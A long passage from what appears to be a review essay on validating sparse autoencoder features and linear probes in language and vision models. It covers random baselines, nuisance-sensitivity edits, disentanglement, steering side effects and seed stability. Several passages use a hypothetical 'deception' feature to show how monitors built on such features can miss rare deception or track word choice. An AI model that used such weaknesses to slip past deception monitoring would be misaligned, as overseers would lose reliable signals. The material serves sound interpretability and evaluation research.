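In the frozen-decoder SAE, the feature directions are random, but training still shapes the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Descriptions and sparse probing depend only on the encoder's scores. A feature could therefore come to respond to French text, and be correctly described as "French text", even though its direction is random. The result is further evidence that these tests don't evaluate the directions, but it doesn't show that the features respond to nothing in particular.

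The main results for the frozen decoder use random directions drawn to match the covariance of Gemma's real activations, so they favor the directions in which those activations vary most.

The soft-frozen decoder leaves even more room for learning. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Then

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

also has length 1 and satisfies the constraint. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a feature can have an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any concept direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that these features have practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of an arbitrary concept direction. That is correct, but a feature could carry a lot of information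 about a concept without being that close.

Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the possible overlap from 0.6 to about 0.31, but one-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. These small drops make the result harder to dismiss, although 0.31 is about 15 times the typical overlap between random directions.

The frozen encoder is the fairest test of whether a feature's response has to be learned, because each score starts from a random weighted sum of the activation. It does worst at one-feature probing, where its accuracy of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that SAEBench reported for single entries of the activation. Only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7, but that is enough to make a good description of one feature hand-picked from a large dictionary weak evidence that training the SAE achieved anything.

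### A test with known features

The same paper includes a test on artificial activations whose true directions are known. The researchers generated the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then compared its directions with the true ones.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a close match for only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of scores on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The data therefore contained the information needed to find the directions, but the other designs had learned different dictionaries that reconstructed the activations reasonably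 well.

The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as in real text. The most common were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. A dictionary can miss this many features and still reconstruct well because, with these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the activity.

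This is a clear counterexample to the idea that good reconstruction guarantees the right features. We shouldn't assume the percentages hold for language models, because the artificial features occurred independently and were packed very tightly. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where restricted versions of it remained competitive with full training. But the bias toward common features is worrying for safety work. If deception is rare in the text used to train an SAE, the dictionary could miss its direction.

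### Baselines for a single feature

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three restricted versions on the same data, run the same tests on all of them and compare the new design with each version separately. A researcher could do something similar for one named feature. Suppose a "deception" feature, chosen from a large dictionary, ranks deceptive answers above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The researcher would train an SAE on a randomized copy of the model, use the same training examples to find the SAE feature that best separates deceptive from honest answers, and test that feature on the same held-out answers.

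If the best feature from the random model reached 0.94, the wording of the answers would probably be enough to explain the original result. The feature might still help sort those answers, but its AUROC would not be evidence that the model had learned to represent deception. A frozen-encoder SAE on the trained model would instead test whether the result depends on a response that the SAE learned.

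If the random baselines reached only 0.60, noise would be a poor explanation for the 0.95, but a nuisance attribute the model had learned, such as financial vocabulary, could still explain it.

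## Experiments that vary one concept in the input

A researcher who suspects that a "deception" score depends on financial vocabulary can rewrite a deceptive answer without mentioning trades or prices, then score it again. If the answer is still deceptive but its score has fallen sharply, the score did depend on that vocabulary.

This is a more direct test of measurement than predicting labels, because two texts with different labels usually differ in many other ways too. Suppose a score is

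$$s = aT + bN$$

where $T$ is the target concept and $N$ a nuisance attribute, as in the restaurant reviews. If 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones have the nuisance, the average scores of the two groups differ by $a + 0.8b$. A difference of 1 is what we'd see if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which would make the score a pure measure of the target. It is also what we'd see if $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, which would give the nuisance five times the target's weight. Editing a text so that only $N$ changes moves the score by $b$, and editing it so that only $T$ changes moves the score by $a$.

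A researcher could also compare texts that happen to have the same $T$ and different values of $N$. This comparison gives discriminant evidence, but the texts may still differ in length, topic or style. A good edit keeps all three the same as in the original text, or nearly so.

### Changing the nuisance and leaving the target alone

Klein ran this test on probes in four settings. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short professional biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used Amazon product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was words like "not" and "never" in one, and the writer's references to themselves ("I", "my") in the other.

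For each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary probes on the activations of a Qwen model and 70 on those of a Gemma model. The probes covered seven layers and three training methods, including logistic regression and the difference between class averages. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples.

The measure of nuisance sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in } s \text{ when an edit flips only } N}{\text{average } s \text{ when } T=1 \;-\; \text{average } s \text{ when } T=0}$$

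The denominator is the class gap, computed on texts where the target and the nuisance are unrelated. A change is positive if it goes in the direction expected from the training correlation. For the score $T + 0.5N$, an edit to $N$ changes the score by 0.5 and the class gap is 1, so $\mathrm{CF}_N$ is 0.5. For a score that measures only $T$, $\mathrm{CF}_N$ is 0.

In the biographies, a language model changed the subject's first name, pronouns and gendered nouns but left everything about their career unchanged. On a scale where nurses average 0 and surgeons average 10, turning a woman's biography into a man's raised the score by 0.9 points with the least sensitive of the accurate Qwen probes and by 4.2 points with the most sensitive. Anyone who used the most sensitive probe to compare men's and women's careers would find a large difference even if the careers were identical.

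The usual accuracy figures didn't show this. The best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 were statistically equivalent to it, with the test placing the difference within 0.01. The training data wasn't contrived either, since 85% of the surgeons in the full collection are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

This was the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among probes equivalent to the best one in each setting:

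| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In three of the settings, equally accurate probes differed in sensitivity by up to several times, while for negation they were all fairly insensitive. The results were worst for restaurant reviews, where rewriting what a review said about the food moved some probes' "service" scores most of the way to the other class. On reviews whose opinions of the food and the service disagreed, the most accurate Qwen probes had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69, although the best of them had reached 0.966 on the ordinary test.

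To check whether any edit would disturb the scores a little, Klein made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither the target nor the nuisance. These edits typically shifted the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap, which is well below the gender, food and first-person effects of the more sensitive probes but close to the smallest negation effects. The placebo edits were smaller than the rewrites of the restaurant reviews, so the comparison there is less exact.

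The restaurant reviews also came with edits to the target, the opinion of the service. These edits moved the scores of the most accurate probes by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, but the food sensitivity of the same probes ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Target edits alone would therefore have made all of these probes appear to measure opinions of service, including those that also responded strongly to opinions of food.

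### Where the contamination came from

The probes picked up a correlation that existed only in their training samples, rather than one in the language of reviews generally. Among the Amazon reviews, 64% of negative ones and 30% of positive ones contained a negation, while first-person references were about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. But when Klein selected training sets with the same artificial 90% correlation for each concept, the probes became more sensitive to the first person than to negation. The typical $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

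Removing the correlation from the training data eliminated most of the problem. For the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews, the average shift among the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero. Probes on the restaurant reviews remained somewhat sensitive to food, and averaging hid part of that sensitivity. With Qwen, edits to the food typically moved an individual review's score by 0.25 of the class gap. Because some scores rose and others fell, the typical net shift was only 0.07.

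Klein traced some of what remained to overlap between directions. In the simplest model, an activation is

$$x = Tu + Nv + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 with overlap $c = u \cdot v$. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples in which $T$ and $N$ have the same value, with the two classes equally common. The difference between the class averages is then $w = u + (2\rho - 1)v$. Editing $N$ moves a probe with these weights by $w \cdot v$, and the class gap is $w \cdot u$, so

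$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{c + (2\rho - 1)}{1 + (2\rho - 1)\,c}$$

With no overlap and $\rho = 0.9$, this gives 0.8, and Klein got about 0.75 in simulations. With $\rho = 0.5$ (no correlation), it reduces to $c$. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't remove the effect of overlap, at least for this simple probe. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had an overlap of 0.65 to 0.83, though logistic probes picked up much less of it than the simple ones.

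Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can reduce this problem with little loss in performance. They can choose the probe that does best on examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as female surgeons and male nurses, instead of the probe with the best overall AUROC. For the Qwen biography probes, this cut the average $\mathrm{CF}_N$ from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by 0.001. Adding probes trained after removing the gender direction from the activations cut $\mathrm{CF}_N$ to 0.03, with a 0.002 loss in AUROC.

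Klein didn't test SAE features, so none of these numbers apply to them. One cause of the contamination should be weaker in SAE features, because nobody fits their weights to concept labels. But researchers do use labels to *choose* a feature, and if the labels are correlated with punctuation, they may choose a punctuation feature. Kantamneni and colleagues did this when they looked for text written by ChatGPT. The same remedy might work there, with features ranked by how well they separate AI texts that don't end in a full stop from human texts that do. Overlap between directions is also a problem for sparse features.

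The measure would also need adapting for sparse features, because ReLU sets their scores to zero on most texts. An edit that changes the underlying sum from −3 to −1, for example, leaves the score at zero. An average over all texts would include many of these zero changes and could make a badly contaminated feature look clean. It would be better to report results separately for texts on which the feature is active before or after the edit.

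### Sentences generated with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse features on English sentences they generated with a grammar. The grammar let them choose each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive science sentence. Every label is correct because the grammar used it to build the sentence.

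They could also set the correlation between two concepts, for example by including extra sentences that were about science and had positive sentiment. They trained several kinds of SAE on about 380,000 sentences, using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on about 1,000 sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. A feature that had merged "science" with "positive" would do badly on that test set because many of its science sentences are negative.

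Two of their measures answer different questions about a dictionary. *Disentanglement* is about whether a feature predicts one concept or several. *Completeness* is about whether one feature or many predict a given concept. Both start from a table of how important each feature is to a classifier that predicts each concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that goes to concept $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ the share of concept $j$'s prediction that comes from feature $i$. With four concepts and $m$ features,

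$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_4 P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i Q_{ij}\log_m Q_{ij}$$

A feature that matters only for tense has a disentanglement of 1. One that matters equally for tense and voice has 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four concepts has 0. In a dictionary of 100 features, a concept that depends on a single feature has a completeness of 1, and a concept spread evenly over ten features has 0.5.

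Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement and low completeness for every SAE design. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Probe performance generally leveled off at about ten features, but for the standard ReLU design it hadn't leveled off even at 50. The model's original activations were much less disentangled.

This is some of the better evidence that sparse features can separate concepts, because the test sentences varied the concepts independently. It also counts against looking for a single sentiment feature, since the best one would be one of about ten. Ordinary probes identified the concepts considerably better than any single SAE feature, until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept they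 want.

One SAE design performed just as well however strong the correlation was. It was trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences, so it learned from contrasts between inputs, much as a researcher does when editing them.

I'd be cautious about reading "sentiment" in its ordinary sense here. The grammar fills its templates from fixed lists of words, so positive sentences contain words like "brilliant" and "remarkable". A feature that responded to a few dozen words of praise would look like a perfect sentiment feature, because the data has no sentences like "I missed my stop because I was still reading", which is positive without using any of those words. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much narrower than the text normally used to train and evaluate SAEs. Disentanglement also covers only the four labelled concepts, so a feature could score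 1 while responding to something the grammar didn't label.

### Clean detectors with messy effects

If a feature tracks only tense, we would expect raising it to change only the tense of what the model writes. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept value, such as "science", they took the feature whose score had the highest correlation with it and set that feature to five times its maximum. They then used probes on the model's last layer to estimate how far each concept had shifted.

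Raising a feature generally made its own concept more likely, but it also changed the likelihood of unrelated concepts. A feature's *selectivity* here is the size of the change in its own concept divided by the total size of the changes in all unrelated concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, SAE designs and training correlations, and the highest value for a single feature was 1.29.

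Those figures look worse than they are because the denominator is a sum. For a "science" feature, it adds up the changes in seven unrelated values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments). At a selectivity of 0.25, the average unrelated value changes 4/7, or 57%, as much as "science" does, which is a serious side effect. At 0.84, it changes about 17% as much, which many people could accept.

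Each feature had several effects of its own, and the side effects don't seem to come from features interfering with one another. When Mueller and colleagues raised two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of raising each one separately, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

One possible explanation is that the features that best detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output. The effects were larger, but if anything slightly less selective. Another possibility is that five times the maximum is so far from normal that the model's later layers, or the probes that measure the result, respond unusually. The probes didn't respond to unrelated concepts on ordinary sentences, but that check didn't cover activations pushed this far.

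Either way, the two results are compatible. High disentanglement is evidence that a feature's score measures tense in these sentences, but only weak evidence that the model uses that feature, and only that feature, to handle tense.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Image-editing models have made it practical to change one thing in a photograph, which is harder than changing a word in a text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to test SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, two vision models that turn images into vectors. The concepts came from human annotations of two photograph collections, one of birds labelled with attributes such as "striped breast" and one of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

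They first had to decide which features go with which attribute. Since an attribute may be split over several features, they looked for small groups, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Treat each feature as simply active or inactive on each image.
2. Find the feature that best matches the attribute's labels, with more weight on precision than on recall.
3. Set aside the labelled images that this feature covers.
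4. Find the feature that best matches the labelled images still uncovered, and add it to the group.
5. Stop when an addition no longer improves the group's overall F1 score, or when the group has three features.

The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Suppose ten images show a striped breast. Feature A is active on five of them and on no other images, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Feature B is active on four of the remaining five and on one image of a plain-breasted bird. Together they detect nine of the ten with one false positive, which raises the F1 to 0.9. Feature C would detect the last image but add three more false positives, lowering the F1 to 0.83, so the procedure leaves it out.

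Bigger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score that an untrained SAE got with the same procedure.

For the birds, the editing model received a photograph and a reference image and changed one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the same bird, pose and background. For the scenes, it removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. After checking, the dataset had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

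The perturbation score asks whether the matched groups switch on and off when they should:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

Here $\Delta_{add}$ is the share of pairs in which the group for the added attribute switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $\Delta_{rem}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute, and should be negative. For example, if the "spotted" group switches on in 40 of 100 edits from solid to spotted and off in 5, $\Delta_{add}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, $\Delta_{rem}$ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added.

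Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, so this test isn't easy to pass by accident, unlike several others that random dictionaries nearly passed. Two existing measures of how consistently a feature responds to one kind of image were much worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from untrained ones on the bird photographs.

More surprisingly, when Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, the larger ones often matched the labels better but responded worse to edits. With CLIP and the bird photographs, the TopK design matched the labels increasingly well up to 2,048 features, but its perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, while the perturbation scores of most designs went on to fall. Across all the SAEs tested on scenes, how well they matched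 the labels had almost no correlation with how well they responded to edits, and the correlation was negative when each attribute had only one feature.

There are exceptions. On the birds, label matching and response to edits rose and fell together for two of the four designs. The Matryoshka design kept improving on the scenes up to 2,048 features, although its scores were lower overall. The declines were generally milder with DINOv2, and on the birds the Matryoshka design did best at the largest sizes.

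The decline may occur because larger dictionaries have room for features that merely accompany an attribute. If one species nearly always has a spotted breast, a feature for that species will match the "spotted breast" label well, but it won't activate when someone paints spots on a different bird. The feature matched to "sports ball" in the scenes looks like an example of this. The four images that activated it most strongly were all about tennis, and one contained no visible ball. In another case, a group matched to orange upperparts was also active on birds that were orange underneath.

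These results suggest that a better match with labels doesn't guarantee a better response to the attribute itself. They don't establish that larger dictionaries are worse for language models. The dictionaries tested were tiny compared with the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million features. On the bird photographs, two of the designs also reconstructed new images less well as the dictionaries grew, which suggests overfitting to a small collection.

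Klotz and colleagues also checked the attributes they hadn't edited. The groups matched to those attributes should have stayed the same, but they switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. The researchers call these rates low. I think 21% is rather high, because each edit leaves dozens of attributes unchanged, and the group matched to any of them could switch. Some of the switching may come from slight changes the editing model made elsewhere in the picture. A placebo edit like Klein's, such as moving a twig in the background, would help show how much.

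Treating features as on or off also hides one kind of contamination. A feature would pass this test perfectly if it were active on exactly the right images, even if its score also depended on a nuisance variable. This is a problem for anyone who compares scores, though not for someone who only wants to know whether the concept is present.

### Edits that change more than intended

These experiments depend on clean edits, and many edits aren't clean. Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier to check their edited images, then inspected the scenes by eye and rejected 36% of the pairs the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. They didn't inspect every bird pair, and they estimate that roughly 10% of the rest are faulty.

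Klein used two language models as judges, neither of which was under test. Each judge received the original and edited texts in random order, with no indication of which was the original or what the edit was meant to change. An edit counted only if both judges reported that the target was unchanged, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Both also had to report that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used word lists to check this. The judges accepted 93% of the gender swaps but only 41% of the food edits, which people had written.

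The restaurant reviews had human labels, so Klein could check the judges. By those labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, up from 83% before filtering, but the judges had rejected half of the correct ones. Klein also planted errors in edits that had already passed. Both judges missed a reversed opinion at most 8% of the time, and a change in the strength of an opinion up to 18% of the time.

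Changes in the strength of the opinion are a particular problem for the negation edits. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes the negation but also makes the complaint harsher, so even a perfect sentiment score *should* change. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12% to 22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. One of these edits replaced "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary". The small negation effects are therefore hard to interpret. Flawed edits can't explain away the gender effects, because those effects are too large and the gender edits too clean. Klein's ranking of the probes also stayed much the same with or without the filter.

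Sometimes it isn't possible to edit an input so that only one concept changes. Klein tried a fifth setting, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, and swapped the group named in each comment for another. The judges rejected most of the swaps. If a comment is about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, for example, making the couple straight also changes the accusation. Klein excluded these results from the main analysis.

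Another approach is to search for existing pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 nearly always differ in style and stroke width too. It pairs each image of one digit with an image of the other to minimize the total distance between paired vectors. This gives the closest available pairs if distance between the vectors reflects similarity in everything except the digit. But the vectors come from the model under study, so the method doesn't match images on properties the model ignores.

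Deception would need a different kind of edit, because the same words can be honest or deceptive. "I sent the invoice this morning" is a lie only if the speaker didn't send it. A researcher could keep the answer fixed and change an earlier line of the conversation, such as a log entry showing whether the invoice was sent. A "deception" feature that responded to the wording of the answer would then activate about equally on both versions. Researchers could still disagree about whether the model knew what was in the log or was only role-playing.

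### Nuisances nobody named, and features nobody uses

An edit tests only the nuisance variable it changes. Probes that ignored gender might still have responded to the length of a biography or the name of a university, and Klein accepts that their sensitivity to anything untested is unknown. A researcher could test the most likely alternatives first, then the concepts of neighbouring features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly requires that a description hold up on new contrasts and distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

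Edits to the input also cannot show that the model uses what the score tracks. That survey constructs a counterexample with an activation of three numbers, which we can adapt to the "French text" feature. Suppose the first number is 1 for French and 0 for English, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third is also 1 for French and 0 for English, and it makes the model continue in French. A feature that adds the first two numbers would respond correctly to every translation and ignore every nuisance edit, so it would measure French perfectly even though the model uses only the third number to continue in French.

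## Agreement across training runs, dictionary sizes and methods

Editing a text tests a feature of only one trained SAE. Training starts from random values, so repeating it with a different random seed may produce a dictionary that has no "French text" feature, or has one that responds to different texts. That would be a failure of reliability, and psychologists have a formula for how much low reliability limits validity.

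### Reliability and the ceiling on correlations

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus random error. The reliability of $X$ is the share of its variance that comes from the true score:

$$R_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Random error spreads the scores out without relating them to anything else, so it lowers every correlation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

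$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation between two scores and $r_{T_X T_Y}$ is the correlation between their true scores. Since $r_{T_X T_Y}$ can't exceed 1, $r_{XY}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$. A sentiment score with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore correlate at most 0.7 with an error-free criterion. If the criterion is a human rating with a reliability of 0.81, the maximum is 0.63.

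Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.70 between static and dynamic ratings of attractiveness. With a reliability of 0.73 for both kinds of rating, a perfect true correlation would show up as 0.73, so the corrected correlation is 0.70/0.73, or 0.96. With a reliability of 0.84, the corrected correlation is 0.83.

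An encoder always gives the same activation the same score, so simply retesting a sparse feature would yield a reliability of 1 and be useless. A better retest would score paraphrases of the same texts, or retrain the SAE and compare the scores from the two versions. The main retraining studies mostly compare the features' directions instead of their scores.

### Training the same SAE twice

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, after trying two seeds. A later study was much less reassuring. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting values differed.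 The numbering of features is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair them up:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

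Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds. In one comparison, only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One, described as "Definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", had a detection score of 0.91. Features that appeared in more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that a feature would appear in a second run.

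Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training far more often. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2, and for each feature in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. They also compared designs:

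| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most consistent but reconstructs activations less well. Consistency also depends on the language model. In dictionaries of 65,536 features, about 2% of features were unstable in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M. Longer training reduces instability at first, but about 8% of the TopK features on GPT-2 were still unstable after ten billion tokens. These figures may look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoders to match.

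An SAE trained on little data can share very few features with one trained on much more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. Yet all three SAEs stayed close to the reference in one-feature sparse probing accuracy. Two dictionaries can therefore predict concept labels about equally well even when few of their features closely match.

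### What recurs when single features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the unstable features from the reconstruction harmed the model's next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features were also more often about spelling. Among features with reasonably good description scores, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

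The unstable features did occupy the same region of activation space across runs. For example, suppose several concepts lie in one plane, and an SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might settle on 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can reach every point in the plane with positive scores, but the closest pairs have a similarity of only 0.5, so none of the features match.

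Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Hu and colleagues cite the study as a case where the stable unit of description is larger than a single feature.

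The explanation is plausible, but the shared region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions are spread, was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Knowing that unstable features occupy a somewhat smaller region is useful, but nobody could label a region of 450 dimensions with a single concept such as "French text".

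When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but feature descriptions could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a good description that a feature reflects something the language model learned, though it is poor evidence that the feature's name is right. A feature for final full stops might well recur in every run even if it were wrongly named "written by ChatGPT".

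### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested completeness and indivisibility, mainly on eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features.

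Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE counts it twice. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the SAE with 768. One was for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where that feature was active than on other inputs, compared with 13% for the larger SAE.

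To test whether features are indivisible, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and rebuilt each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions from about four of its own. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

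The evidence for incompleteness is strong, since the added features measurably improved the smaller dictionaries. The evidence for divisibility is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists may lie in the unexplained 45%. Telling Einstein apart from four random features is also fairly easy. In any case, a feature can measure a concept that has parts. If the "Einstein" score rises exactly when a text mentions Einstein, the feature measures that concept even though its direction is a mixture of science and fame.

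Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. Their theory predicts that a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad concept and its subtypes. They tested this on concept hierarchies of word prefixes, geography and species. SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered every level best, and some broad concepts did fade at intermediate sizes and then return. They also trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. These results come from two text-embedding models, so they may not hold for the inner layers of a chatbot, but they make it hard to dismiss SAE features as accidents of training.

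### Whether low overlap limits validity

*Case Study*, a web page that grades SAE features against the standards of measurement theory, argues that low agreement between seeds "places a ceiling on validity". This reasoning follows the logic of Spearman's formula, but the overlap figures are not reliabilities. A reliability describes how one score varies over many texts, while the 42% figure is the share of one dictionary's features that have a counterpart in another.

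Treating the share as a reliability gives absurd results. It would mean that no feature in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, not even one that recurred in all nine runs, could correlate above $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.65, with a perfect measure of its concept. Adding ten thousand random features to each dictionary would lower this limit without changing any of the "French text" feature's scores.

A proper reliability study would fix a rule for choosing the feature, such as "the one that best separates these French and English texts", and apply it to each retrained SAE. It would then correlate the chosen features' scores on new texts. Even that correlation wouldn't set an upper limit on how well every run's feature tracks the concept. Suppose one run's feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the true amount of French in a text, another's has a correlation of 0.50, and their errors are unrelated.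 The two features then have a correlation of 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) with each other, which implies a ceiling of 0.69 on each feature's correlation with the true amount. The first feature exceeds that ceiling because the calculation wrongly assumes that the two features are equally good.

A feature that appears in only one run may still measure its concept well, and a researcher can check this by testing the feature on new texts. Agreement between runs matters more to someone who recommends the whole procedure, such as by telling developers to train an SAE on their own model and monitor whichever feature looks like "deception".

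Low overlap is a much bigger problem for the idea that a dictionary is the model's own list of concepts. If training reliably recovered such a list, two runs on the same activations would return nearly the same one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss, so a true list might exist that each run only partly recovers. The stable features are the best candidates for that list, but stability doesn't prove they belong on it, because every run has the same training objective. The sparsity penalty favors absorption whatever the seed, so a "begins with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" could appear in every run.

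### Two concepts and three methods

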